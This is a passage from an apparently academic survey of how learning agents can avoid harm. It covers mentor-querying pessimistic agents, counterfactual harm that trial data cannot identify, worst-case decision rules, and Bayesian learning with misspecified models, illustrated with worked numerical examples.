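Cohen and colleagues also prove that if an agent is certain to approach optimal value in every computable environment, then for any event, it will with probability one either cause that event or lose the ability to cause it. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly maximal reward forever. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to do things that could destroy it, which the paper calls incapacitated. They state that their results apply to all known asymptotically optimal agents, and they list Thompson sampling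 as one.

An alternative is an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The agent asks the mentor to act more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In a simple environment where mistakes can be permanent and the mentor is weak, this agent outperformed both the asymptotically optimal agents and the mentor.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which appeared in the previous section, also relies on a mentor. It plans for the worst case among its top-ranked models, whose combined weight exceeds β. At each step it decides as follows whether to ask the mentor, with all values on a scale from 0 to 1:

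1. It selects the plan with the highest worst-case value over these models, and calls that value Y.
2. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor's behaviour from its posteriors. It calculates X, the value of acting like that mentor in that world.
3. It draws a positive random number Z, for example from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

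For example, if X is 0.8 and Y is 0.5, the agent asks the mentor with probability 0.15.

In the example with A and B, suppose each harmless step brings a reward of 1 and each harmful one 0.5. B is then worth 0.95, and A is worth 1 or 0.8. With equal weights and β = 0.95, both models are in the set, so the agent's own plan is B and Y is 0.95. Suppose A is harmless and the agent knows that its mentor always chooses A. When the agent draws the harmless model, X is 1 and it asks the mentor with probability 0.025. If asked, the mentor chooses A, and the agent learns from the result. After six harmless trials, which take about 335 steps on average, the harmless model's weight exceeds 0.95 and the agent chooses A itself.

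Cohen and Hutter prove three main results, assuming that the candidates include the true model of the world and the true model of the mentor:

- In the limit, the value of the agent's policy is at least that of the mentor's, with probability one.
- The probability that the agent asks the mentor tends to zero, with probability one.
- For any event in a broad class, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it tends to zero as β approaches one.

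The first result has a proof by contradiction. Suppose imitating the mentor kept looking better than the agent's own plan by some fixed margin. The agent would then keep asking the mentor, and would see what the mentor's behaviour leads to. The forecasts of the models in the agent's set would converge to the truth about that behaviour, so the worst-case value of imitating the mentor would become accurate. But the agent's own plan has the highest worst-case value of all plans, so the margin could not last.

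The third result holds even if nobody can describe the event in advance. But it requires a β very close to one if the true model's prior is small, as in the previous section's example. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. If the true model's weight in that example rose from 0.01 to 0.5, β would only need to be 0.9975 instead of 0.99995.

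### Why matching a mentor is not minimising harm

If the mentor in the last example always chose B, X would never exceed 0.95 and the agent would never ask. The agent would match its mentor exactly, satisfying the first two results, but its regret would stay at 0.1 forever. With a richer set of models and a β close to one, the agent is unlikely ever to take an action that the mentor would never take, so a harmless action that the mentor avoids will probably stay undiscovered.

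The agent can do better than its mentor when it can learn how from the mentor's behaviour. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which brings a reward of 1, and tails, which brings 1/2. In the long run, the pessimistic agent picks heads more than half the time. But the theorem guarantees only that the agent does at least as well as the mentor, which is a weak guarantee if the mentor is careless. The theorem about unprecedented events does not stop the mentor from causing one, and it no longer covers that event afterwards.

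The guarantee is also about reward, so it amounts to avoiding harm only if the reward reflects every harm that matters. A later section covers harm that no experiment reveals. The theorem also compares the agent and the mentor from the same position, so it leaves out whatever the agent lost in reaching that position.

Cohen and Hutter point out that no agent can have a general bound on its regret when environments contain traps. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one of which leads to permanent harm, and nothing it can observe beforehand indicates which. Whatever rule it follows, it has a probability of at least one half of choosing the harmful door in at least one of the two possible worlds. A mentor who knows which door is safe can spare the agent that risk, but only if the agent asks before it chooses.

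## When the data cannot show which action is harmful

An agent can still learn the effects of an untried action by trying it later. But it cannot learn some other facts about harm, whatever it does, because models that differ on those facts predict exactly the same data.

Data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of data would determine its value. More precisely, Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, call a quantity identifiable if any two admissible models that give the same probabilities to everything observable also give the quantity the same value. We can therefore prove that a quantity is not identifiable by finding two admissible models that give the same probabilities to everything observable but give the quantity different values.

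### Odds that never change

If two models give the same probabilities to all possible data, their odds never change from the prior odds. Suppose that in the coin example both models say the coin is fair but differ on action A, which has harm probability 0 under one model and 0.9 under the other, the alarming model. Action B has harm probability 0.1 under both. The alarming model's prior weight w stays the same after any number of tosses, so under the averaging rule the agent chooses A forever if w is below 1/9 and B forever if w is above 1/9. With w = 0.05, its regret is 0.8 at every step if the alarming model is true, and with w = 0.2, its regret is 0.1 at every step if the other model is true.

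The other rules have different cut-offs. The agent chooses B when w is above 0.5 under the single-model rule, above 0.1 under the joint-score rule, at least 0.05 under the credible-set rule with α = 0.05, and above 0 under the most-alarming-model rule. Under all five rules, the prior determines the agent's choice, which never changes.

The same problem can arise when an agent learns about harm from records. In the earlier example from Bengio and colleagues, accurate records cannot distinguish a model of actual harm from a model of recorded harm. If the model of recorded harm starts with nine times the weight of the other, it still has nine times as much after a million accurate records. The odds change only if the recorder fails, and then they move on average in the wrong direction, toward the model of recorded harm, because the agent's data come from the recorder. If someone disables a sensor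 and it shows no harm during an accident, that reading fits the model of recorded harm and counts against the model of actual harm.

### Harm compared with what would have happened

Some definitions of harm lead to this problem even when every record is accurate. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common view in philosophy, that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare the action with a default action ā, such as a placebo. Suppose the agent takes action a in context x and the outcome is y. Let y* be the outcome that ā would have produced, and let U be the person's utility. The harm is

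Σ P(y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over the possible values of y*. Because of the maximum, cases where the default would have been worse count as zero and do not offset the harm. Averaging over y gives the expected harm before the agent acts. If utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm of a treatment is the probability that a patient dies with it and would have survived without it.

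Richens and colleagues illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. So 80 per cent of patients survive with either treatment. But treatment 1 kills nobody, and half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.1.

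The gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Here the gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2), so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how averse the agent is to causing harm. With any positive λ, the agent prefers treatment 1.

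To choose the least harmful action, an agent must know how much harm each action would cause. Richens and colleagues calculate this for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a model that other researchers had fitted to trial data. They find that a dose below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the drug's effect by only 2 per cent. But the calculation relies on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses. Outcome data alone cannot confirm these assumptions, because nobody observes one patient's response to two doses at the same time.

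### A trial that cannot count its victims

Suppose that in a very large randomised trial, 60 per cent of patients survive with a treatment and 50 per cent survive without it. Patients fall into four groups according to whether they would survive with the treatment and whether they would survive without it. The table shows the percentage of patients in each group for three populations that would all produce these results.

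| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Survive only with treatment | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Survive only without treatment | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Die either way | 40 | 20 | 0 |

In each column, the first two rows add up to 60 and the first and third add up to 50. Let k be the share of patients in the third row, whom the treatment would kill. It cannot exceed 0.4, because only 40 per cent of patients die with the treatment. Every value from 0 to 0.4 is possible, however many patients the trial enrols.

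*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves the general result. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the survival rates with and without treatment, k can lie anywhere between max(0, μ₀ − μ₁) and min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁). The trial identifies k only if, in almost every group of patients with the same recorded characteristics, at least one of the two options gives everyone the same outcome.

Recorded characteristics can narrow the range. Suppose half the patients are young, with a survival rate of 90 per cent with treatment and 40 per cent without, and half are old, with a survival rate of 30 per cent with treatment and 60 per cent without. The overall rates are still 60 and 50 per cent. But the treatment must kill between 0 and 10 per cent of the young and between 30 and 60 per cent of the old, which is between 15 and 35 per cent of all patients.

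*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that splitting patients into at most four groups is enough to reach the tightest possible bounds on this share. Four groups are probably enough because the lower bound depends on which survival rate is higher, the upper bound depends on which of μ₀ and 1 − μ₁ is smaller, and these two comparisons sort patients into four groups.

Treating only the young would give each group the option with the better survival rate. Yet up to 10 per cent of the young and 30 per cent of the old might have survived only with the other option. Kallus shows that when a policy gives every group its better option, it is always possible that nobody would have done better with the other option, but the data usually cannot confirm this.

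If harm means a bad outcome, the trial identifies its probability, which is 0.4 with treatment and 0.5 without. Treating is therefore the harm-minimising action, and a Bayesian agent with a suitable prior will learn this. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) calls harm interventionist if more people in some group are expected to die when treated than when untreated, and counterfactual if the treatment would kill some people who would otherwise live. With trial data alone, the lower bound on k is positive exactly when some recorded group does worse with treatment, so the two definitions detect harm in the same cases, but only the interventionist definition gives a definite amount.

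### Which preferences a trial can settle

An agent may not need to know k. In the trial with survival rates of 60 and 50 per cent, treating has a value of 0.6 − λk under the penalty that Richens and colleagues propose, compared with 0.5 for not treating, so treating is better if λk is below 0.1. If λ is below 0.25, this holds for every k from 0 to 0.4. For larger λ, the right action depends on where k falls in that range, which the trial cannot show. If λ = 1, so that killing a patient counts twice as much as failing to save one, the agent should treat only if k is below 0.1.

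Koch and Imai determine which preferences avoid this problem whatever the survival rates turn out to be. They assume that treatment is as good as random among patients with the same recorded characteristics, and that every such patient could have received any of the options. A trial then identifies the difference in expected loss between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of two kinds of terms:

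- terms that depend on the decision and on the outcome of one option, whether or not the decision-maker chose it
- a term that may depend on the outcomes of all the options together, but not on the decision.

The average of each term of the first kind depends only on how often each outcome follows one option, which the trial measures. The other term can be impossible to identify, but it is the same for every policy, so it cancels when policies are compared. A penalty for killing patients is not additive because it depends on the decision and on the same patient's outcomes under two options.

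With two options, an additive loss always ranks policies the same way as some loss that depends only on what actually happens, but with three or more it need not. Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who can release a defendant, impose supervision or order detention. The judge may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. This regret depends on the outcome of only one option, release, so its average is identifiable from suitable data. The judge may also want to penalise a release that leads to a crime supervision would have prevented. That penalty depends on what the same person would do under both release and supervision, so its average is not identifiable.

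If we assume that the treatment never kills anyone, k is zero and we no longer need the missing data. A trial can refute this assumption, as it does for the old patients above, but cannot confirm it in general.

### Preparing for the worst of what remains open

When the data leave several models open, an agent can still prepare for the worst of them. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, divide the unknowns into two parts. The data identify one part, φ, such as the two survival rates. They only restrict the other part, θ, such as the share k, to a set of values that depends on φ. The agent has finitely many possible decisions and proceeds in two steps:

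1. For each decision d and each φ, it finds R(d, φ), the largest expected loss from d over all values of θ that φ leaves open. This is the maximum risk.
2. It averages R(d, φ) over the posterior for φ and chooses the decision with the lowest average.

The loss can be harm itself or regret. The rule here takes the worst case over every value of θ that φ allows, and the agent needs no prior for θ. The credible-set rule also uses a worst case, but it excludes a model whose weight is too low, even if no data could count against that model.

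The agent eventually makes the decision it would make if it knew φ exactly, provided that the posterior for φ concentrates on the true value, the maximum risk is bounded and continuous, and a single decision has the lowest maximum risk. The agent's eventual decision may not be the least harmful one. With λ = 1 in the trial, the value of treating could be as low as 0.2, so the agent settles on not treating. If k is zero, it loses 0.1 in value on every patient from then on.

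Christensen and colleagues also prove that the rule uses the data efficiently. They measure efficiency by how far a rule's average maximum risk exceeds that of an oracle that knows φ. They multiply this excess by √n because it would otherwise vanish for any reasonable rule as the sample size n grows. They average the result over true values of φ within a distance of order 1/√n from a fixed point, where sampling error can still change the decision.

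Their first theorem states that the rule is optimal by this standard for any smooth, positive prior on φ, under regularity conditions on the data and the posterior. All such priors lead to the same behaviour in large samples. Averaging over bootstrap estimates, which come from resampling the data, works equally well. Their second theorem states that, under a condition on ties, any rule that behaves differently in large samples does strictly worse.

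The plug-in version estimates φ and minimises the maximum risk as if the estimate were exact. It can do strictly worse when the maximum risk has a kink. Suppose a trial with 100 patients in each group finds 50 per cent survival in both. The upper bound on k is the smaller of μ₀ and 1 − μ₁, so its plug-in estimate is 0.5. But the estimates of μ₀ and 1 − μ₁ each have a standard error of 0.05, so at least one of the true values is probably below 0.5. With a flat prior, the posterior average of the smaller one is about 0.472.

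With 10,000 patients in each group, the average would be about 0.497. The difference from 0.5 shrinks only as fast as the standard error, in proportion to 1/√n, so it can matter in a close decision at any sample size. For a smooth function, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/n and soon becomes negligible, as it did for the probability of two heads in an earlier section.

The paper uses the rule to decide whether to offer job training to young men and women in Germany in 2010. The evidence is 14 randomised trials, mostly of other populations. Christensen and colleagues assume that the effect in Germany differs from the effect in each trial by at most 0.25 times the distance between the two populations, measured by characteristics such as age, sex and unemployment. Each trial gives a lower and an upper bound on the German effect. The highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound set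 the range of possible effects. Minimising worst-case regret means offering the training if the upper bound is at least as far above zero as the lower bound is below it.

For young men, a US trial gives the highest lower bound, −0.319, and a Brazilian trial gives the next highest, −0.330. The trials' average standard error is 0.034, so the Brazilian bound could actually be the higher one. The plug-in rule ignores this uncertainty, as it does with the smaller of two survival rates, and recommends against the training. The rule that averages over the posterior recommends the training. For young women, the leading bounds are further apart, and both rules recommend the training.

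The recommendation also depends on the factor of 0.25, which Christensen and colleagues chose because the factor of 0.025 used in an earlier study ruled out every value of the effect. A larger factor would widen the bounds. The proof of optimality assumes the bounds are correct, so it doesn't guarantee that the recommendation is optimal if they are wrong.

### The prior or the worst case

An agent with a full prior could instead average over θ. The best reason to do so is that the agent may know something useful about θ. For k to be 0.4 in the trial, every patient who died with the treatment would have had to survive without it. Doctors who know how the disease and the drug work may find this absurd, and a worst-case rule does not use their knowledge. The table shows, for each criterion, how strongly the agent can object to killing patients and still treat.

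| Criterion | The agent treats if λ is below |
|---|---|
| Average, with a prior mean of 0.05 for k | 2 |
| Average, with a prior mean of 0.2 for k | 0.5 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 0.5 |
| Smallest worst-case loss | 0.25 |

The first two rows also show the main objection to the prior. Two agents with the same values and the same unlimited data can disagree forever because they started with different beliefs about k. As Christensen and colleagues point out, data never update the prior for θ given φ, so this prior affects the decision even asymptotically. An agent with a good reason for its prior may accept this, but if it chose the prior for convenience, its decision is partly arbitrary.

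A worst-case criterion removes this dependence, although the last two rows show that the agent must still choose between loss and regret. In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) raises a deeper objection that applies when an agent has some beliefs about θ but not a complete prior. Such an agent can update each prior in a set and choose the action with the best worst case over the resulting posteriors. Lim shows that this procedure can bring back beliefs the agent had ruled out.

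In Lim's example, a policymaker must approve or reject a policy. Its effect in a study population, φ, is −2 or 2 with equal probability. Its effect in the target population, θ, lies within 1 of φ. The policymaker believes that θ is zero on average, so the expected value of θ must be −t when φ is −2 and t when φ is 2, for some t between 1 and 3. Approving the policy has a loss of −θ, and rejecting it has a loss of zero. Before seeing any data, the policymaker expects a loss of zero from approving, whatever t is.

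Now suppose a signal reveals the sign of φ correctly with probability 0.9. After a bad signal, the expected θ is −0.8t, and the worst case is t = 3, with a loss of 2.4. After a good signal, the expected θ is 0.8t, and the worst case is t = 1, with a loss of −0.8. The two signals are equally likely, so the worst-case loss from always approving averages 0.8, although every prior in the set puts the expected loss at zero. This average combines t = 3 after a bad signal with t = 1 after a good one, which contradicts the belief that θ is zero on average. A policymaker who must either always approve or always reject, and who approves in a tie, would approve based on the original beliefs but reject based on the updated worst cases.

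Lim proves that the updated worst cases are consistent with the original set of priors if and only if the agent chooses the set of permitted beliefs about θ separately for each value of φ. New data then change only the weights on the values of φ. Requiring θ to be zero on average violates this condition because it links beliefs about θ at the two values of φ. Lim argues that agents should take the worst case after seeing the data only when the condition holds. Christensen and colleagues' rule satisfies it because the rule allows every belief about θ that is consistent with φ.

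The condition also allows a compromise between the prior and the worst case. For each φ, the agent can give weight 1 − ε to its beliefs about θ and weight ε to the worst possibility. In the trial, with a prior mean of 0.2 for k and ε = 0.25, the agent acts as if k were 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25, and treats if λ is below 0.4. The agent has to choose ε by judgement, because it cannot learn from data how far to trust its beliefs about k.

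## When no candidate model is true

The proofs that an agent learns the true model assume that this model is among its candidates. Most practical models are simplifications, so an agent's candidates are often all false. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that more data weaken the influence of a bad prior but generally do not reduce the effect of a wrong set of models. The agent may still become certain of one false model, which can make it choose the more harmful action forever.

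### Where the posterior goes

Suppose the agent compares two false models, m₁ and m₂, using independent observations from a true distribution m₀ that is not among its candidates. Each observation z adds log [p(z | m₁)/p(z | m₂)] to the log of their posterior odds. The average step is

KL(m₀, m₂) − KL(m₀, m₁)

so the odds move towards the model with the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If there are finitely many candidates and one of them is closest, its weight tends to one. For example, an agent that considers only coins with heads probabilities 0.6 and 0.8 becomes certain of the 0.6 coin if the real coin is fair.

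Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of models he called the asymptotic carrier. The set may contain several models, and he gave an example in which the posterior never settles on fixed weights for them. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior settles on a single model, even a false one.

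Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters. They prove that the posterior concentrates around the closest model, m*, under two main conditions, which resemble Schwartz's:

- The prior gives enough weight to models whose divergence from the truth is almost as small as that of m*.
- The class of models is not too complex, so that statistical tests can separate m* from the models further away.

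A false model can still be good enough for the decision. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that an agent can learn how an average response depends on some input even if it wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed. But the same agent can misjudge rare events. Suppose harm occurs when a response exceeds its average by three standard deviations, and the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. The closest normal model has the right average and standard deviation, but the probability of harm under that model is 0.0013, while the true probability is 0.0069.

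If two models are equally close, the average step is zero and the posterior may never settle, as in the earlier example of a fair coin and two candidates that give heads probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. In Remark B.1 of their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues use the law of the iterated logarithm to show that the swings keep growing. After a million tosses, a typical lead is about 1,000 heads or tails, which gives odds of roughly 10 to the power 600 for one of the two false models. An equal mixture of the candidates would forecast the next toss correctly, but the fraction of tosses at which the posterior is near equal weights shrinks toward zero. If the two models recommend different actions, the agent switches between those actions forever.

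### Why the closest model may not be the safest

Suppose an agent has a long record of independent uses of an action, each with a good, minor or disastrous outcome. The agent considers two models and gives them equal prior weight.

| | Good | Minor | Disaster | Divergence from the truth (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.305 |

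An alternative action has a true disaster probability of 0.01, and both models estimate it correctly. If harm means disaster, the alternative minimises harm. Model 2 overstates the danger of the first action and would lead the agent to choose the alternative. Model 1 understates that danger by a factor of 20 but is much closer to the truth overall, so its weight tends to one. The agent then prefers the first action forever, with a regret of 0.01 per use. Over 10,000 uses, the first action causes about 200 disasters, compared with about 100 for the alternative.

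Each disaster counts against model 1, multiplying its odds against model 2 by 0.02. But 50 uses bring on average only one disaster, along with 25 good outcomes and 24 minor ones. Each good outcome multiplies the odds by 0.625, and each minor one multiplies them by 3.3. Together, all 50 outcomes multiply the odds by about 530,000.

Using a more cautious decision rule with the same candidate models only delays the mistake. For each rule, the table shows how high the odds of model 1 must be before the agent takes the more dangerous action, and how many recorded uses are needed to reach those odds if the log odds grow at their average rate.

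| Rule | Odds of model 1 to model 2 | Recorded uses |
|---|---|---|
| Single-model | 1 | 1 |
| Averaging | 4.4 | 6 |
| Joint-score | 5 | 7 |
| Credible-set, α = 0.05 | 19 | 12 |
| Most-alarming-model | 50 | 15 |

Counting the disasters would reveal the problem. Model 1 predicts one disaster in 1,000 uses, but about 20 occurred. Under model 1, the probability of that many is less than one in a billion billion. But Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, and model 2 fits the good and minor outcomes so badly that the agent remains certain of model 1. The agent needs to check separately whether its leading model fits the data at all.

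Rarer disasters have even less influence on which model is closest. If a disaster has a small probability q and a model understates it by a factor of 20, the error adds only about 2q nats to the divergence. If the disaster is one in a million, a slight error about everyday outcomes can add more than that.

### Whether anyone can verify realisability

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues move the safety problem without solving it. The bounds require the system's candidates to include the true model. Verifying this for a system that acts in open-ended settings would mean showing that the system can represent everything relevant to harm. The note argues that this restates the original safety problem, and calls the guarantee and its condition "co-circular". It also argues that the bounds provide no approximate guarantee when the condition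 fails.

The circularity is only partial, because knowing that a set contains the right model is easier than knowing which model is right. For example, someone who knows that a coin's tosses are independent and have a constant probability of heads also knows that the right model is among those with heads probabilities from 0 to 1.

A separate argument, not part of the bounds themselves, limits regret when the leading model is close to the truth. Suppose the model's divergence from the truth is at most d for the outcomes of every action. By Pinsker's inequality, each of its harm forecasts is within √(d/2) of the true harm probability, so an agent that chooses the action with the lowest forecast has a regret of at most √(2d). To guarantee a regret below 0.01 this way, d must be below 0.00005. But the argument requires a limit on the model's error even for actions that nobody has tried. In open-ended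 settings, nobody has an independent way to establish such a limit, so the objection still applies there.

One response is to make the class of candidates so broad that it must contain a correct model. In their 2026 paper on an AI predictor, Bengio and colleagues require at least one candidate to be a correct causal model. They allow models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, with a prior that falls exponentially with length. They cite the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any procedure that follows definite rules. From this they conclude that the class can express every known scientific model.

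An agent whose candidate models are programs can learn the truth even if no program matches it exactly. For example, if a coin's probability of heads is a number that no program can compute, programs can approximate it as closely as desired. Each approximation has positive prior weight, so the agent still learns the probability, by Freedman's result for observations with finitely many values.

Breadth has costs, however:

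- The true model may have a tiny prior weight. If its shortest description takes 1,000 bits, its weight is around 10 to the power −301. To guarantee that the credible set contains it, the agent must also keep extremely implausible models, some of which may predict disaster from harmless actions.
- No computer can evaluate all programs, and an approximate posterior can leave out the correct one.
- More models will fit the same data while disagreeing about harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their class contains distinct causal models that data cannot distinguish.

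The model class must also cover future events, and the paper requires each of them to follow a causal mechanism that already governs some past event. A hazard with an entirely new mechanism would violate this requirement. Even if a program could be written to describe the hazard, that alone would not give the agent reason to expect it.

Another reply is to accept that the true model may be missing. Bengio and colleagues (2024) note that their concentration theorem can be adapted by replacing the true model with the set of candidates closest to it. The weight of this set then tends to one. But adapting their harm bound in the same way only bounds the closest model's harm forecast, which is 0.001 in the disaster example, and not the true probability of 0.02. An infinite class may not have a closest model at all. If the coin is fair and the candidates have heads probabilities 0.5 + 1/k for k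 = 3, 4, 5 and so on, every candidate has another that is closer to the truth.

The 2026 paper also states that the posterior can be mistaken when the candidates are wrong. It makes this problem explicit by assuming that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, but the assumption does not solve it. In the disaster example, even a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would give a disaster probability close to 0.001.

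### Tempered posteriors

Statisticians have proposed several changes to Bayes' rule for agents whose models are wrong. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w, usually below one, so that the agent learns more slowly:

p_w(m | D) ∝ p(m) · p(D | m)^w

Jewson explains that the main purpose of w is to correct overconfidence. Suppose an agent estimates an average and assumes that its measurements have a standard deviation of 1, when the true value is 3. With plenty of data, its 95 per cent interval contains the true average only 49 per cent of the time. Setting w to 1/9 makes the interval three times as wide and restores 95 per cent coverage.

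Tempering can also limit how far an unlucky run of data lowers the weight of the closest model. When the true model is a candidate, the odds of a rival against it never rise on average, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability that they ever get high. When every candidate is false, the odds against the closest model can rise on average. In the disaster example, each observation multiplies the odds of model 2 to model 1 by 1.94 on average, because a single disaster multiplies them by 50. The odds still tend to zero with probability one, but Ville's inequality no longer limits how high they rise first. With w = 0.4, the average factor is just below one, so the inequality applies again, and the weight of model 1 stays above 0.047 forever with probability at least 0.95. Kleijn and van der Vaart use powers of likelihood ratios in a similar way to build their tests.

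But this protects the model that leads to the more harmful action. Any fixed w does not change which model is closest and only slows the agent down. With w = 0.4, the most-alarming-model rule takes about 37 recorded uses, instead of 15, to reach the wrong action.

If w shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, the agent never becomes certain of any model. In the example of the two equally close coins, each coin's weight then tends to one half, which gives the correct forecast for the next toss. In the disaster example, w = 5/n leaves model 2 with a weight of about 0.21. The averaging rule then forecasts a disaster probability of 0.011 for the first action and correctly chooses the alternative. With w = 10/n, the forecast is 0.004 and the rule chooses the first action. The agent cannot determine from the posterior which value to use, and it never becomes certain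 of a model even when that model is true.

### Fitting models to harm

Another approach is to judge models only on what matters for the decision. Bengio and colleagues list a version of this among their open problems. They suggest looking for bounds that rely on partial theories, such as an explanation of how something might go wrong, so that the agent would not need a single model that gets everything right.

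The disaster example shows why this could help. If the agent records only whether each use ended in disaster, the divergence from the truth is 0.041 nats for model 1 and 0.012 for model 2. The posterior now moves to model 2, and the agent chooses the safer alternative. Learning is about nine times slower because the agent ignores the difference between good and minor outcomes.

Generalised posteriors, also called Gibbs posteriors, allow any measure of fit. Jewson starts from the fact that the ordinary posterior is the distribution over models that minimises the sum of two terms: the average negative log-likelihood and the divergence from the prior. Replacing the negative log-likelihood with another loss ℓ gives

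p_ℓ(m | D) ∝ p(m) · exp(−w · ℓ(D, m))

If a single candidate has the lowest average loss, the agent then settles on it. Jewson cites Jiang and Tanner, who used classification errors as the loss and proved that this improves predictions when the model is wrong.

Which model has the lowest average loss depends on the loss function. In the table below, the first three rows show how much each model's average loss exceeds that of the truth, and the last row shows the true probability of disaster under the action chosen using each model.

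| Loss | Model 1 | Model 2 | The posterior favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on all outcomes | 0.041 | 0.305 | Model 1 |
| Log loss on disasters only | 0.041 | 0.012 | Model 2 |
| Squared error on disasters only | 0.00036 | 0.00090 | Model 1 |
| Disasters caused by the recommended action | 0.02 | 0.01 | Model 2 |

Predicting disasters well therefore does not ensure a good decision. Squared error favours model 1 because its forecast of 0.001 is nearer to 0.02 than model 2's forecast of 0.05, even though only model 2 ranks the two actions correctly. The loss in the last row measures the decision directly, so the agent ends up with the candidate whose recommendation causes the fewest disasters.

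To use that loss, the agent needs to know how often each recommended action causes disasters. If it has a long record for every action, it can count the disasters and hardly needs a model. Models are most useful for actions without a record, but a model that gives good advice about familiar actions may give bad advice about new ones. The agent also can't fit a model to harm if the data do not show harm.

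The scale of the loss is another difficulty. Multiplying the loss by ten does not change the agent's eventual model, but it makes the agent confident much sooner. A general loss lacks the natural scale that a likelihood has because probabilities must add up to one, so someone has to choose w. Jewson describes methods that match the width of the posterior to how much the estimate would vary across repeated samples.

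Some popular alternatives to the log loss could make an agent less safe. The log loss grows without limit as the probability a model gave to an observed event approaches zero, so a few outliers can change the estimate a great deal. Jewson reviews losses that reduce this sensitivity, which helps when the outliers are faulty measurements. But a disaster is also a rare event to which the leading model gave a low probability, and an agent that treats it as an outlier discards its best evidence of danger.

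### Adding a margin

An agent could also keep its model and add a safety margin to the forecasts. Van Oosten and Wang describe such an adjustment, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It has to be separate from their rule for cautious agents because their ambiguity set shrinks as the posterior concentrates. If the posterior concentrates on a false model, the set shrinks around that model and no longer protects the agent.

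A simple margin of this type uses the highest disaster probability among all distributions within divergence r of the model. In the disaster example, the true distribution is 0.041 nats from model 1. Setting r just above that raises the forecast for the first action from 0.001 to 0.020, which is no lower than the true value.

But applying the same margin to every action does not change the order of their forecasts. The alternative's forecast also rises, from 0.01 to 0.05, so an agent that minimises the adjusted forecasts still chooses the first action. To correct the choice, the margin must be larger for actions that the model describes badly. If the alternative were so well tested that it needed no margin, any r above 0.014 for the first action would be enough.

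Adding the same margin to every forecast does affect a guardrail. If the guardrail blocks actions with a forecast above 0.015, it allows both actions without the margin and blocks both with it. The margin therefore prevents the first action, whose true risk is 0.02, but also the alternative, whose true risk of 0.01 is acceptable.

The size of the margin is the hardest part to justify. Andrews and colleagues point out that data can show that a model's error is at least a certain size, but not that it is no larger. In the class of priors they study, a Bayesian should act on the closest-fitting parameter value without a margin only if they believe the model's error is negligible. Even after the data have shown that the model is badly wrong, the Bayesian must still believe that the error is as small as the data allow. Small changes to such a prior can stop the posterior from concentrating on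 the closest-fitting value.

Assuming a fixed limit on the error has the strange consequence that the range of possible true values narrows as the sources disagree more. Suppose two sources estimate the same harm probability, and the agent assumes that the squares of their errors add up to at most 0.01. If the estimates are 0.10 and 0.14, the true value must lie between 0.052 and 0.188. If they are 0.05 and 0.19, it must lie between 0.11 and 0.13, because the disagreement alone accounts for most of the permitted error.

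Andrews and colleagues propose intervals that widen in proportion to the disagreement and require no limit on the error. In this example, the second interval would be 3.5 times as wide as the first. The intervals have the right coverage on average under priors in which errors in all directions are equally likely. If both sources omit the same hazard, they agree and the interval shrinks to a point, so it does not reveal the error.

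### Acting and learning with the wrong models

When the agent's actions determine its data, the closest model can depend on what the agent does. Suppose actions A and B and models X and Y have the following harm probabilities.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Model X | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Model Y | 0.6 | 0.2 |

An agent that believes model X takes action A. The results of A fit model Y better, so the agent comes to believe Y and switches to action B. The results of B fit X slightly better, so the agent returns to X and the cycle repeats. Under both the averaging rule and Thompson sampling, the agent takes A about 10 per cent of the time forever, and its average regret stays at about 0.01. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study such agents in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* and note that their actions sometimes fail to converge.

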